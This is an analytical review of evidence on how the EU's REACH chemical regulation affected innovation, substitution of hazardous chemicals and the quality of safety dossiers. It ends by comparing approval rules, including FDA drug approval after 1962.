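*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2022) examined the effects of financial disclosure using the size thresholds above which European firms must publish their accounts, together with a German reform that tightened enforcement. Forced disclosure reduced the number of innovating firms in an industry but not total spending on innovation. Smaller innovators lost out because their accounts revealed useful information to rivals, and other firms benefited from it. REACH differs in that its costs come mostly from producing safety data rather than revealing them. But if registration had a similar effect, a study that measured only total research spending would not show that small firms had stopped innovating.

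## Did listing hazardous chemicals lead to safer ones?

Even if REACH had little effect on the total amount of research, it may have changed what chemists worked on. Most of the evidence is about the listing of substances of very high concern rather than registration. The authorities list each chemical on a particular date, so researchers can compare it with chemicals listed later or not at all. They have looked at what companies patent and how much of the listed chemicals companies still use.

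Listing a chemical is a stronger signal than requiring a dossier on it, so a law that required only dossiers might have had a smaller effect. Registration still contributes indirectly, because the authorities use the dossiers when they decide what to list.

### Patents on listed chemicals

*Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation* (Biggi, 2023) studied 3,120 patent families, which are groups of applications that protect the same invention in different places. Each family claimed at least one of 44 substances that ECHA put on the Candidate List between 2008 and 2011, such as DEHP, boric acid and chromium trioxide. Companies filed about 31% of the families after the substance was listed and the rest before, going back to 1978.

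Biggi matched each later patent with earlier ones that had similar characteristics, such as the number of inventors, technical fields and citations. The later patents claimed 39.8% more compounds, and 23% more compounds that no earlier European patent had claimed. They were also more likely to combine compounds in a new way, by 2% according to the paper's abstract and 4% according to its results table. Biggi concluded that listing pushes chemists to explore further from what they know.

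The main problem is that the patents were not matched on filing year. If patents claim more compounds over time for any reason, such as better software for listing variants, that growth shows up as an effect of REACH. If the typical later patent were filed 15 years after its matches, growth of about 2.3% a year in the number of compounds per patent would produce the whole 39.8%.

The number of compounds in a patent also measures how broad the claim is, not how many inventions the firm made. Chemical patents often list hundreds of combinations, with the valuable one hidden among them. A firm that doesn't know which plasticiser the authorities will list next might claim 98 variants instead of 70 without testing any more of them. The total number of claimed compounds can even fall as patents get broader. If firms filed 100 patents with 70 compounds each before the listing and 60 with 98 each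 afterwards, the average patent would be 40% broader, but the total would drop from 7,000 to 5,880.

The sample is also poorly suited to detecting safer chemistry, because every patent in it claims a listed substance. If a company responded to the listing of DEHP by inventing an unrelated plasticiser, and left DEHP out of its claims, the invention is not in the data.

Biggi treats listing as meaning that firms can no longer make or use a substance without authorisation, but this is true only of substances on the Authorisation List. If the effect is real, it came from the warning that a Candidate listing gives firms, not from a ban.

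The printed results are also hard to interpret. The two main estimates are increases of 0.398 and 0.230, but their standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are far larger, at 15.825 and 1.487. If those standard errors are labelled correctly, neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. Three different matching methods also give identical estimates to three decimal places, which is very unlikely. The 39.8% figure therefore deserves little weight.

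Biggi's 2024 article has a much better design, a staggered difference-in-differences, which uses the fact that ECHA listed chemicals at different times. DEHP joined the Candidate List in 2008 and the solvent 1-methyl-2-pyrrolidone in 2011, so patents on the solvent in 2009 and 2010 can help show what would have happened to DEHP patents without a listing. A general trend towards broader claims affects both groups and cancels out. Biggi also gave more weight to comparison patents that resembled the affected ones.

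Biggi studied European patents from 1990 to 2016 and found that they became substantially more novel after hazardous chemicals were listed. The chemicals in them also became less toxic, by an amount that was statistically significant but not necessarily large. This is the best patent evidence that REACH steered research towards safer chemicals.

The comparison could still understate or overstate the effect. A solvent maker that guessed in 2009 that its product would be listed next may already have started looking for alternatives, which would make the estimated effect too small. If chemists moved from listed chemicals to unlisted ones that were equally toxic, the chemicals in the comparison patents would become more toxic and the effect would look too large. Patents also don't show whether a company stopped selling the old compound after patenting a safer one.

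### Did companies use less of the listed chemicals?

Sweden keeps unusually good records of chemical use. Companies there must report each year the amounts of chemicals of concern they make or import. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) uses these reports to track 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. All 97 were on the Candidate List by 2016, and 36 had moved on to the Authorisation List.

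ECHA used a version of synthetic control, comparing the 36 substances with a stand-in built from the others. Volumes were 0.528 lower on a natural-log scale, which means firms used about 41% less than they otherwise would have (e^−0.528 ≈ 0.59), but the data are consistent with a cut of anywhere from 3% to 64%.

The agency then repeated the calculation as if each substance had joined the Authorisation List three years earlier than it did, and found no effect for those years. This is good evidence that firms were not already abandoning the 36 substances faster than the others.

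The 41% could still mislead, partly because the average gives every substance equal weight, however much of it firms use. If firms cut a chemical used at 1,000 tonnes a year by 5% and one used at 1 tonne a year by 63%, the average cut on ECHA's logarithmic scale would be 41%, but total use would fall by only 5%.

The comparison substances were also on the Candidate List, or joined it later, so the estimate covers only the additional effect of the Authorisation List. If Candidate listing had already cut the use of each substance from 100 tonnes to 80, and the Authorisation List then cut the use of some to 47, the estimate would be a 41% fall, although the two lists together had cut the use of those substances by 53%.

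On the other hand, some firms may have switched from a substance on the Authorisation List to one that was only on the Candidate List. Suppose they used 100 tonnes of each, then cut the first to 70 and raised the second to 118. The method would show a cut of 41%, because 70 is 59% of 118, but use of the first fell by 30% and total use of the two by 6%.

ECHA cautioned that Swedish consumers may still have bought foreign goods that contain these chemicals or were made with them. Authorisation does not cover imported articles, so part of the cut could have come from production moving elsewhere. ECHA also said it would take data from other countries to tell whether the result holds across the EU.

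Most of these chemicals lack EU-wide data detailed enough for a similar test. EU consumption of chromium compounds fell steeply after chromium trioxide joined the Candidate List in late 2010, but ECHA pointed out that the recession could explain the drop just as well.

### Releases into wastewater

ECHA's second test covers the whole EU but measures pollution rather than use. About 30,000 industrial plants report their releases of 91 pollutants to a European register. After leaving out pollutants with too few reports, the agency compared three that had been added to the Candidate List with 14 others.

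| Pollutant | Estimated fall in releases | Did the result hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,2-dichloroethane, a solvent | 66%, 2011 to 2017 | Yes, in ECHA's judgement |
| Nonylphenols | 74%, 2015 to 2017 | No; the fall began two years after listing and the estimate failed a placebo test |
| Octylphenols | Not reliable | No; the comparison did not follow the pollutant's path before listing |

Even the result for 1,2-dichloroethane is weaker than the Swedish one. Releases had already fallen by about two-thirds between 2007 and 2011, before any effect of listing, and the comparison group's releases had fallen almost as much. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption, based on the comparison group, that the decline would have stopped without listing. ECHA chose that group using only five years of earlier data, and the group's largest components were benzene and a pollutant that comes mostly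 from burning fuel.

A plant can also reduce its releases by treating its wastewater better, without using less of the chemical. Most 1,2-dichloroethane goes into making vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC, and that kind of use is exempt from authorisation. ECHA thought it plausible that firms cut their use because of the listing, but acknowledged that it had not accounted for other environmental laws.

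### Why companies switched

ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020) reports a survey sent to 554 companies and industry associations, and 96 companies replied. Of the answers, 34% came from firms that had replaced a hazardous substance, 26% from firms that were replacing one and 29% from firms that planned to. The other 11% came from firms with no such plans.

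The firms could give several reasons for switching. REACH restrictions made up 19% of the answers, authorisation 15%, customer demand 13%, the firm's own sustainability policy 13% and public image 8%. Only 2% of the answers mentioned financial gains from the alternative. This supports the weaker version of the Porter hypothesis, that rules prompt some innovation, but not the claim that the innovation usually pays for itself.

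These motives overlap. Some companies told ECHA that they pursued their sustainability goals by moving away from chemicals on the Candidate List, and a customer may demand a change because it expects a restriction. So a firm could have named customer demand as its reason even if the law had prompted that demand.

The prospect of a rule often prompted firms to start replacing a chemical. Among firms that attributed their switch mainly to authorisation, 56% of answers dated the start of the work to before the chemical was added to the Authorisation List. For restrictions, a third of answers dated the start to when the authorities announced that they intended to propose one. This need not conflict with the Swedish result, which shows no early drop in volumes, because a firm can spend years testing before it buys less of the old chemical.

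The time and cost varied enormously.

| Time needed to switch | Share of firms | One-off cost above €1 million | One-off cost below €100,000, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 years | 44% | 11% | 77% |
| 4 to 6 years | 20% | 49% | 22% |
| More than 7 years | 36% | 57% | 32% |

Companies that switched quickly had usually already identified possible alternatives. The slow ones often had none, or needed customers to approve the new product. One food-packaging firm expected its customers to take five years to approve a replacement for a chromium coating. A company that used 1,2-dichloroethane said an alternative would cost over 98 million euros to install and about 12 million a year to run, and would make a worse product.

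Sometimes customers kept firms from replacing a hazardous chemical. One firm that plates parts for aircraft undercarriages had a workable alternative to chromium and used it in its other processes, but kept using chromium for the undercarriage parts because its biggest customer insisted.

ECHA sent the survey mainly to companies that had applied for permission to keep using a chemical, and to their customers. Firms that found a cheap substitute early would have had no reason to apply, so the survey probably exaggerates how hard it is to switch. ECHA also thought some respondents were expressing their general feelings about the law, which could have inflated the reported costs.

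### The case of PFOA

PFOA is a fluorinated chemical that manufacturers used to make non-stick and water-repellent products. DuPont dumped it into the Ohio River near its West Virginia plant for about 60 years, and researchers have linked it to kidney and testicular cancer. The EU put it on the Candidate List in 2013 and later banned most uses.

Mollo's master's thesis found that research spending fell among Italian manufacturers while their intangible assets grew. Accounting could explain part of this pattern. Italian rules let a firm record some development costs, but not research costs, as an intangible asset. If a company moves 200,000 euros from exploratory research to developing a PFOA-free coating and records the money as an asset, its research spending falls and its intangible assets rise by the same amount, even if it still employs the same chemists on the same budget.

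Company accounts also cover the whole business, and PFOA may be a small part of it. A master's thesis about one chemical in one country can suggest how firms adjust, but it is not strong evidence of a general pattern. Accounts cannot show whether the new coating is safer, either. DuPont replaced PFOA in some processes with GenX, a related fluorinated compound that the EU added to the Candidate List in 2019.

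### Replacing one hazard with another

Chemists call it a "regrettable substitution" when firms replace a hazardous chemical with a similarly harmful one. The best-known example is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in food cans and heat-sensitive receipt paper. Many firms replaced it with bisphenol S, which differs only slightly in structure. *Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that bisphenol S turned out to mimic oestrogen and harm embryos as much as BPA does.

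An EU restriction on BPA in heat-sensitive paper took effect in January 2020. Companies told ECHA that the main obstacles to replacing BPA were the price and supply of alternatives. They expected even bisphenol S to be hard to get in large quantities, and it was difficult to find more than 1,000 tonnes of any other substitute. Firms in that position are likely to take whatever is available, whether or not it is safer.

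A similar problem arose with phthalates, the family of plasticisers that includes DEHP. ECHA added three of them to the Candidate List in 2008, a fourth in 2010 and two phthalate mixtures in 2011. A firm that replaced dibutyl phthalate with the similar diisobutyl phthalate in 2008 would have seen its substitute listed two years later. Listing a whole group at once avoids this, but the authorities then need evidence about the whole group.

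A maker of DINP, another alternative to DEHP, described the opposite problem. It said that customers were slow to switch to DINP because the authorities were assessing whether it harms reproduction, and that it was losing sales to an alternative from Asia that REACH authorities were not assessing. Buyers who avoid chemicals under review may choose ones that nobody has examined.

Biggi and colleagues tried to measure how common bad replacements are. They studied the Stockholm Convention rather than REACH. The convention is a global treaty that banned or severely restricted 12 long-lasting pollutants, including DDT, from 2004. They looked for patents on 283 chemicals that resemble the 12 in structure or function, then used computer models to predict from each compound's structure whether it was toxic and persistent. They counted a patent as regrettable if at least one of its compounds was predicted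 to be both. Of 21,305 patent families, 3,943 were regrettable and 11,624 were safer, with the rest in between.

The researchers compared the regrettable patents with safer ones from unrelated fields. Before 2004, there were on average 1.83 regrettable patent families a year for each chemical and patent office. The treaty raised that average by 2.74 relative to the comparison group, an increase of about 150%. The researchers concluded that the ban had encouraged harmful substitutes rather than safe ones.

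That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. To show that firms chose harmful substitutes over safe ones, a study would have to compare both kinds within the same field. The researchers left out more than half of the safer patents because they came from the same fields as the regrettable ones, and firms might have filed those in response to the treaty too. This made sense because a comparison group should not be affected by the policy, but it means safer patents in the affected fields could have grown as fast as the regrettable ones.

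The definition of a substitute is also very broad. About 93% of the patent families count as alternatives to chlordane, an insecticide used against termites. One of the largest holders is the tyre maker Goodyear, with 345 regrettable families, though it was probably not developing termite insecticides. But the search excludes substitutes that look nothing like the banned chemicals, and these may include some of the safest.

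As a rough check, the results for individual chemicals suggest that general trends explain only a small part of the rise, although nearly all the data come from the same broad group of chemicals. Dioxins and furans are unintended by-products, so no firm needs substitutes for them and the treaty should have had no effect. The estimated increase for them was 12%, compared with 401% for the insecticide dieldrin. The figures for DDT are less supportive, because the number of regrettable patents on its substitutes in the United States fell after the country banned it in 1972.

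Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations for why firms would replace a banned chemical with a harmful relative. Chemists know the old family of compounds and factories can already make them, so a close variant is the cheapest option. Firms may also follow the letter of the law, which bans named substances, without pursuing its purpose.

Companies told ECHA that they used the Candidate List, or their customers' lists of banned chemicals, to decide what to avoid, which fits the second explanation. A chemical can be missing from these lists because it is harmless or because nobody has studied it yet. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies recorded how individual firms weighed the hazards of the alternatives.

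These findings are in some tension with Biggi's 2024 result that patents became less toxic after REACH listings, but both could be true. Average toxicity can fall while the number of harmful substitutes grows, if the number of safer ones grows faster. The threat of further listings may also matter more under REACH than under the early Stockholm treaty, which covered only a fixed list of twelve chemicals. Companies learned from the successive phthalate listings under REACH that a close relative of a listed chemical could be next.

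### Which chemicals get listed

All of these estimates depend on the authorities' choice of which chemicals to list, which was far from random. In 2013, ECHA expected about 1,500 chemicals to qualify as substances of very high concern. By February 2020, the Candidate List covered 303, counting the members of each group separately. Companies were neither making nor importing 144 of those in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

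More hazardous chemicals were more likely to be listed. Among the 22,425 substances registered by then, the odds of being on the list were 184 times as high for a chemical with the highest score for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm as for one with the lowest, other things equal. But the number of countries where firms made or imported a chemical mattered more. The odds were about 520 times lower for a chemical made or imported in every country than for one made or imported in none.

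National governments propose many of the candidates and also sit on the committee that decides. One likely explanation for the pattern is that governments prefer to list chemicals that few domestic companies would defend. They may also want to block a hazardous chemical before anyone adopts it as a substitute, which would be a sensible use of the list.

Listing may also have caused some of the pattern. ECHA listed the first substances in 2008, two years before the earliest registration deadline. If a firm gave up a chemical because of the listing and never registered it, the chemical would later appear to have had no producers. The pattern therefore probably overstates how much the authorities avoided chemicals in use, though such withdrawals are unlikely to explain all 144.

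This selection makes some apparent successes hard to judge. ECHA noted in 2021 that it had received no applications for almost half of the substances on the Authorisation List, and took this as a sign that firms had replaced them. But in early 2020, 36 of the 86 individual substances on that list had no registered producer or importer, so for many of them there may have been no European use left to replace.

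The patent studies have a related problem. If the authorities tend to list chemicals that industry is already leaving, patents would have become more novel, and the chemicals in them less toxic, anyway. Difference-in-differences corrects for this only if industry was leaving the comparison chemicals at the same rate.

The Swedish estimate is less exposed, because it covers chemicals that Swedish firms used and the volumes showed no separate decline in the three years before listing. It may still not apply to chemicals the authorities have avoided listing. Widely used chemicals are harder to give up, as the company facing a 98-million-euro conversion found, so listing them might reduce their use by less. But they also have more customers, so a safer replacement would have a bigger market.

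## Were the safety data any good?

The patent studies and surveys found little sign that registration reduced chemical research, but this could be partly because firms did not fully comply. If a company leaves a required 100,000-euro study out of its dossier and nobody notices, its measured spending will understate the cost of full compliance by 100,000 euros.

### Two checks

Until June 2016, software alone checked whether a registration was complete before the firm received a registration number. The software could confirm that a firm had filled in the section on a 90-day animal study, but a firm that gave a poor reason for skipping the study could still pass.

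ECHA later checks the content of selected dossiers in a compliance check. Its staff compare the data with what the law requires at that tonnage and draft a decision demanding whatever is missing. Experts from the member states must agree on the decision unanimously, or it goes to the Commission. Once the decision is adopted, the firm has a deadline to supply the data. If the firm doesn't supply them, ECHA turns to the national authorities, which enforce the law.

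At first the law required ECHA to check at least 5% of registrations. The target rose to 20% in 2019, and the agency had met it by 2023, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, covering 2,380 substances.

Counting registrations overstates how widely ECHA checked, because one check counts for every firm that shares the data. In 2024, ECHA's 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). The 2,380 substances checked are only about a tenth of those on the register. The 2,380 figure is uncertain, since ECHA had reported 3,200 a year earlier and a running total should not fall. ECHA has checked more of the high-volume chemicals, including about a third of the registrations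 at 100 tonnes or more.

### How often ECHA found gaps

Most of the checks found something missing.

| Period | Compliance checks | Dossiers with gaps, or decisions demanding data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2013 | More than 1,000 | 69% |
| 2016 | 183 | 168 (92%) |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 (74%) |
| 2023 | 301 | 251 (83%) |
| 2024 | 313 | 208 (66%) |

ECHA's director of evaluation gave the earliest figure at a workshop in Berlin, whose abstracts appear in *Mind the Gap*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The figures for 2016 and 2018 come from Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) and Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*, a software vendor's blog post. The percentages for 2023 and 2024 are approximate, because some of the decisions probably followed checks from earlier years.

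ECHA mostly checks dossiers it suspects of having gaps, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how many dossiers are deficient overall. If 30% of all dossiers were deficient and ECHA was good at spotting them, it could find problems in 90% of those it checked.

The missing data were often expensive to produce. In 2016, ECHA made 156 checks on chemicals of particular concern and asked for 805 items, about five per dossier, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018), part of its review of REACH. Of these, 550 concerned harm to fertility or the unborn, mutations, or long-term harm to aquatic life. The number of gaps per dossier has not obviously fallen since. CIRS Group reports that ECHA sent 1,198 decisions asking for 6,693 items from 2021 to 2025, between five and six per decision.

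Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU system, got a very different result for new chemicals. *Information on evaluation activity in 2024*, from the national safety regulator HSE, covers 38 registrations of substances new to the market. Only six (16%) needed more data. However, just three of the 38 were for 100 tonnes or more, so most of these firms had to submit few tests and had less room for error.

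### The German reviews

BfR and Germany's environment agency wanted to know about dossiers in general, so they did not select suspicious ones. The first part of *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) aimed to screen all the dossiers for existing chemicals at 1,000 tonnes or more, except those from firms that had simply joined a shared submission. It assessed 1,814 of 1,932.

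The reviewers used decision trees to rate each dossier on eight topics, three on health (such as damage to genes) and five on the environment (such as whether the chemical builds up in living things). On each topic, a dossier could be adequate, deficient or "complex", meaning the screening could not settle the matter, or it could propose a future test. A dossier that was deficient on any topic counted as deficient overall.

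By this standard, 58% of the dossiers were deficient and 42% were unresolved. Only one dossier passed on every topic. Most of the deficient dossiers fell short on one or two topics, often because the firm had tested a material that did not match the one it registered or had not followed the appropriate test guideline.

The fact that only one dossier passed sounds worse than it is. If a dossier had a 40% chance of a clear pass on each of the eight topics, independently of the others, only about one in 1,500 would pass on all eight. The screening also left most substitutes for a standard test unresolved, however good they were.

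The second part of *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined the substitutes for standard tests in the same dossiers. Depending on the topic, between 19% and 56% of the data were adequate and between 12% and 61% were deficient. The rest were left unresolved, usually because judging an old, non-standard study would have taken too long.

The most useful German figures are for chemicals at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in the third part, screened 2,053 dossiers and drew 500 of them at random for closer checks. On average across the topics, 45% of the entries were adequate, 24% were deficient and 31% were unresolved. Entries on harm to aquatic and other wildlife were deficient in 46% of the dossiers, so at least that share had a deficiency somewhere.

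The reviewers point out that these ratings are not legal verdicts. The ratings could be too lenient, because the reviewers checked whether a firm had documented its reason for skipping a test but not whether that reason was scientifically sound. However, ECHA might accept some of the unresolved entries. The random sample therefore suggests that between 24% and 55% of the entries for these chemicals fall short.

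### Meeting the requirements without new tests

REACH lets a firm omit a standard test in several ways. The firm can claim a waiver if the test is unnecessary or impossible. For example, testing whether microbes break down an inorganic salt is pointless. Under "read-across", the firm uses test results from a similar chemical. If alcohols with 10 and 14 carbon atoms have both proved harmless to rats in 90-day studies, the maker of the 12-carbon alcohol can argue that its product is harmless too. It must explain why the chemicals should behave alike, and the borrowed studies must be sound. A firm can also use a computer model to predict a hazard from the chemical's structure, or combine several imperfect studies into one argument, which the law calls "weight of evidence".

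Lawmakers intended much of the reliance on waivers and substitutes, since firms may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. In the Commission's public consultation, most respondents who commented on animal testing complained that ECHA was too reluctant to accept alternatives. When ECHA analysed the dossiers for 6,290 substances in 2016, 89% used at least one waiver or substitute and 63% used read-across. Oertel and colleagues found that standard tests on the chemical itself covered only 12% of the entries at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Of the read-across arguments they checked, 61% met the formal requirements and 17% did not.

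Before REACH, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre forecast how many tests the law would require, allowing for waivers, read-across and computer models. The Commission later compared this forecast with the tests firms had submitted by March 2016 and those they had proposed.

| Type of study | Forecast in 2003 | Done | Proposed | Done or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations, in cells or bacteria | 2,916 | 3,187 | Not needed | 109% |
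| Mutations, in animals | 6,580 | 297 | Not needed | 5% |
| Repeated doses, in animals | 4,751 | 775 | 359 | 24% |
| Harm to the unborn, in animals | 2,893 | 369 | 467 | 29% |
| Fertility, in animals | 2,135 | 73 | 183 | 12% |

Part of the shortfall is due to timing, because the forecast included low-volume chemicals that firms did not have to register until 2018. But timing does not explain a shortfall in studies of harm to the unborn, because firms need those only for chemicals at 100 tonnes or more, and the deadlines for registering those chemicals had passed.

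Some of the missing fertility studies were not the firms' fault. The member states disagreed about which test to require, and between 2011 and 2014 ECHA had to refer 216 draft decisions to the Commission. The Commission held them until it changed the required test in 2015. A firm waiting for a decision on its proposal could legally sell its chemical without the study.

The gaps in mutation testing are harder to excuse. Firms ran slightly more of the tests on cells and bacteria than the Joint Research Centre had expected, but almost none of the follow-up tests in animals. The Commission noted that, for chemicals in the 1 to 10 tonne range, firms seemed to ignore their duty to investigate further when the bacterial test was positive. The requirements for these chemicals are also light, and studies for the Commission estimated that the requirements prevent only about 10% of the health damage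 the chemicals would otherwise cause.

### Stricter checks

ECHA's staff began reading parts of each new dossier in June 2016 and rejected 42 submissions in roughly the first year, or 0.5% of the total. Only 14 were new registrations, and the rest were updates to existing ones. ECHA's Board of Appeal, which hears companies' challenges to the agency's decisions, then confirmed that ECHA could repeat the completeness check on old dossiers. By the time of the Commission's 2018 review, ECHA had withdrawn three registration numbers as a result.

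In a May 2019 statement reproduced by Chemycal (2019), ECHA explained that it had no legal mandate to take a chemical off the market because of what a compliance check found. National authorities make that decision. So a firm can lose its registration for leaving a section blank, but one that fills the section with an inadequate study keeps its registration unless a national authority acts.

Most firms supply the data when ECHA insists. ECHA closed 1,442 cases in its first decade of checks, and 1,235 of them (86%) ended with a compliant dossier, according to BfR's slides *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*. In 2024, about 70% of 241 substances ended with a compliant dossier, and ECHA passed the rest to national authorities.

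Few firms act without a prompt, though. By May 2016, about 64% of the registrations submitted since 2008 had never been updated. When ECHA wrote to the registrants of 270 shortlisted chemicals, they updated 40% of the dossiers within four months. Two respondents to the Commission's consultation suggested that firms neglect their dossiers because those with good data are more likely to face further regulation. In June 2026, ECHA still listed data quality and late updates among its main problems (announcement reprinted in Certifico, 2026). The Council of the EU reports that in April the Commission dropped its plan to revise the law and promised stronger enforcement.

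### Efficient or weakly enforced?

Registration may have been cheap because the system is efficient. Firms already owned many studies, and sharing them cost much less than repeating them. The dossiers contained about 2.5 times as many studies from before 2009 as from after. A study for the Commission that followed a set of reference chemicals found clearly better information after ten years of REACH than before it. Registration also led to stricter classifications for more than 700 substances that may cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm.

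Or it may have been cheap because firms did not do everything the law required. In the random German sample, about a quarter of the entries were plainly deficient, and the tests firms skipped most often were long and expensive.

Both explanations are partly true, but the available data don't show how much of the savings each accounts for. ECHA's totals don't separate firms that closed their gaps after its decisions by writing a better justification from those that had to run the missing study. If most firms only needed a better justification, the original dossiers were sloppy but cheap to fix, whereas if most had to run the study, the early cost figures were too low.

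For the 2013 deadline, firms spent about 101,000 euros less on tests for each substance than the Commission had forecast. If all of that was avoided work that they will eventually have to do, a rough calculation, with an average of 2.31 firms sharing the cost, puts the increase in each firm's bill at about 44,000 euros, from 66,000 to 110,000. For the industry as a whole this is still small, at about 0.15% of a year's sales. But a product that earns 10,000 euros a year would need 11 years to pay for its dossier instead of less than seven, and more firms would drop such products. The true cost could be higher, because at least one of the animal tests cost four times as much as the forecasters assumed.

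The patent data and surveys on research all predate June 2016, so they reflect REACH as enforced before ECHA's staff began reading any part of new dossiers. Full enforcement might have taken more money and staff away from research.

The bias is probably larger for old chemicals than for new ones. Most of the known gaps are in dossiers for chemicals that had been on sale for decades, so the estimates of what it cost to keep those products on the market, and of how many of them firms would have withdrawn, are probably too low. The only figures specific to new chemicals come from 38 British registrations, 32 of which regulators accepted without asking for more data.

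## Does requiring approval slow innovation more than requiring a dossier?

Registration only requires firms to file a dossier, so they could sell chemicals even when their dossiers had gaps. The best-known evidence that safety rules slow innovation comes from American drugs and medical devices, where firms can't sell a new drug or a high-risk device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes a similar approval requirement for general-purpose AI models, so it matters whether the slowdown comes from the need for permission or from the cost of the data.

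### Asking for permission under REACH

REACH has its own approval rule, called authorisation, for chemicals on the Authorisation List. According to *How much does a REACH Authorisation dossier cost?*, a guide by the consultancy EcoMundo, firms need 6 to 18 months to prepare an application of about 200 pages per use. ECHA's committees then have ten months to give their opinions before the European Commission decides.

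In 2015, the European Commission's consultants reported ECHA's estimate that applying for authorisation cost about 230,000 euros. ECHA's later review, *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), gives an average of close to 200,000 euros per use for 2013 to 2019. Fees made up about a quarter of this, the firm's own staff a third, and consultants and other services the rest. The cost fell in the first years and levelled off, then rose in 2018 and 2019 when large pharmaceutical companies applied. Only 84 applicants, or 40%, answered ECHA's questions, and the average leaves out any firm that gave up a chemical rather than pay.

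An average registration for the 2013 deadline cost about a third as much as an authorisation. Authorisations also expire, while registrations do not. Applicants asked for authorisations lasting 11.5 years on average, and ECHA's committees recommended 8.8.

In 2015, firms had submitted no applications for about half of the 31 substances on the Authorisation List. By December 2020 the list had 54 entries, and the deadline for applying had passed for 43 of them. Firms had applied for 28 of the 43 but not for the other 15. ECHA predicted that nine of the remaining 11 would also receive no applications, which would bring the number without any to 24, or 44% of the list. Firms did not necessarily replace all 24, since some of these substances probably had few European users to begin with.

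Applications were concentrated on two groups of substances. Of the 341 uses firms had applied for by January 2020, 122 involved chromium compounds and 97 involved octylphenol ethoxylates, which drug and diagnostics companies use in products such as test kits. Most of the firms that applied for their own use were large. ECHA thought smaller firms might be relying on their suppliers, who can apply on behalf of all their customers.

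The Commission was slow to make decisions. By the end of 2016, the committees had finished about 266 opinions, counting each applicant and use separately, but the Commission had decided only 64 cases. It decided another 46 in 2017. In December 2020, roughly 140 were still awaiting a decision.

For many applicants this delay did little harm, because a firm that applies before the deadline can keep using the chemical until the Commission decides. A firm that applies later can't use the chemical until the decision is made. Slow decisions therefore hold back new uses while existing ones continue. The fees and paperwork for all applications together cost firms only 7 to 9 million euros a year, while ECHA's committees put the benefits of continuing to use the carcinogenic and reproductively toxic chemicals at 8.7 billion euros a year.

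Authorisation is a poor test of how approval affects new products, because it mostly covers established uses of dangerous chemicals that the EU wants firms to abandon. Nobody has measured how many new uses firms gave up because of authorisation.

### What permission adds to the cost of data

Suppose a new product would earn a firm 300,000 euros, and the safety data cost 200,000 euros whether the rule requires filing or approval. Under a filing rule, the firm can launch as soon as it has the data and gains 100,000 euros. If it must wait a year for approval, at an interest rate of 10%, the earnings are worth about 273,000 euros and the gain falls to 73,000. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the authority will refuse, the expected gain is 0.75 × 273,000 − 200,000, or less than 5,000 euros. With the same chance of refusal and a two-year wait, the firm expects to lose about 14,000 euros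 and drops the product.

The data cost the same whether the rule requires approval or only a dossier, but under approval the firm has to pay for them before it knows whether it can sell the product, and then has to wait for a decision. The firm doesn't count the benefit to people a refusal might protect, and protecting them is the reason for requiring approval.

A moderate, predictable wait for approval may do little damage to innovation. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies*, a review, reports that a novel food that takes 12 to 18 months to authorise still earns its maker a return of 16 to 26%, about what such companies aim for. The review also reports that businesses stopped investing in genetically modified crops when decisions took longer than six years.

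The EU's stricter rules for medical devices are a more recent case. Private bodies designated by governments certify most devices that carry significant risk. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report median times of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. Manufacturers say in surveys that they have moved first launches away from the EU, though, like the chemical firms surveyed about REACH, they have an incentive to complain. The Commission's own evaluation also found the process too complex and costly. From February 2027, each phase of an assessment will have a binding time limit, which should shorten the wait without removing the need for approval.

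### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, American law already required new drugs to pass a safety review, but a firm could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 at most. That year, Congress required firms to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the time limit. The reform therefore demanded more data and also made firms wait for the FDA's approval before selling.

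The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic estimate of the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before. Firms launched an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data for 1948 to 1962 to relate launches to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and estimated that without the law firms would have kept launching about 41 a year. He attributed the whole gap of 25 drugs a year to the law, and calculated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

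The weakness of Peltzman's model is that anything it omits counts as an effect of the law. Drug launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that drop to changes in the size of the drug market, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) considered three other explanations for the slowdown in new drugs. Researchers may already have found the easier drugs in the 1950s. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Better toxicology may also have led firms to run more tests voluntarily. The paper used Britain to separate these causes from the law, because British drug firms faced the same science and the same scandal but did not have to prove that their drugs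 worked until 1971.

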